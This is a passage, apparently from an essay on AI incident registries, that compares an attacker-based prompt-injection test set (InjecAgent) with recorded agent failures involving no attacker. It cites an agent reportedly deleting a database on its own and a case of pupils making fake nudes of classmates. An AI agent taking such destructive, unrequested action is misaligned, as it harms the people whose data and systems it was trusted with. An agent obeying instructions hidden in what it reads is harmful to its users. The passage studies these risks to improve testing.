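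Vivid cases are still useful for generating hypotheses and improving tests. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests for AI agents. In every test, an attacker hides an instruction in material that the agent reads. The registry has 92 failures that involved no attacker, 87 of which caused actual harm. An agent could pass every InjecAgent test and still delete a database on its own, as Replit's reportedly did. A developer can add a test for that without knowing how often it happens, but needs some estimate of frequency and severity to decide how much to spend on prevention. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for agents, but anyone can check that InjecAgent's tests all involve an attacker.

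Cases can also reveal harm to people whom a safety test does not cover. Jiao and colleagues describe how pupils in Almendralejo, Spain, used a commercial app in 2023 to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into fake nudes. Testing whether an AI system is safe for the children who use it would not have protected these girls, because they never used the app.
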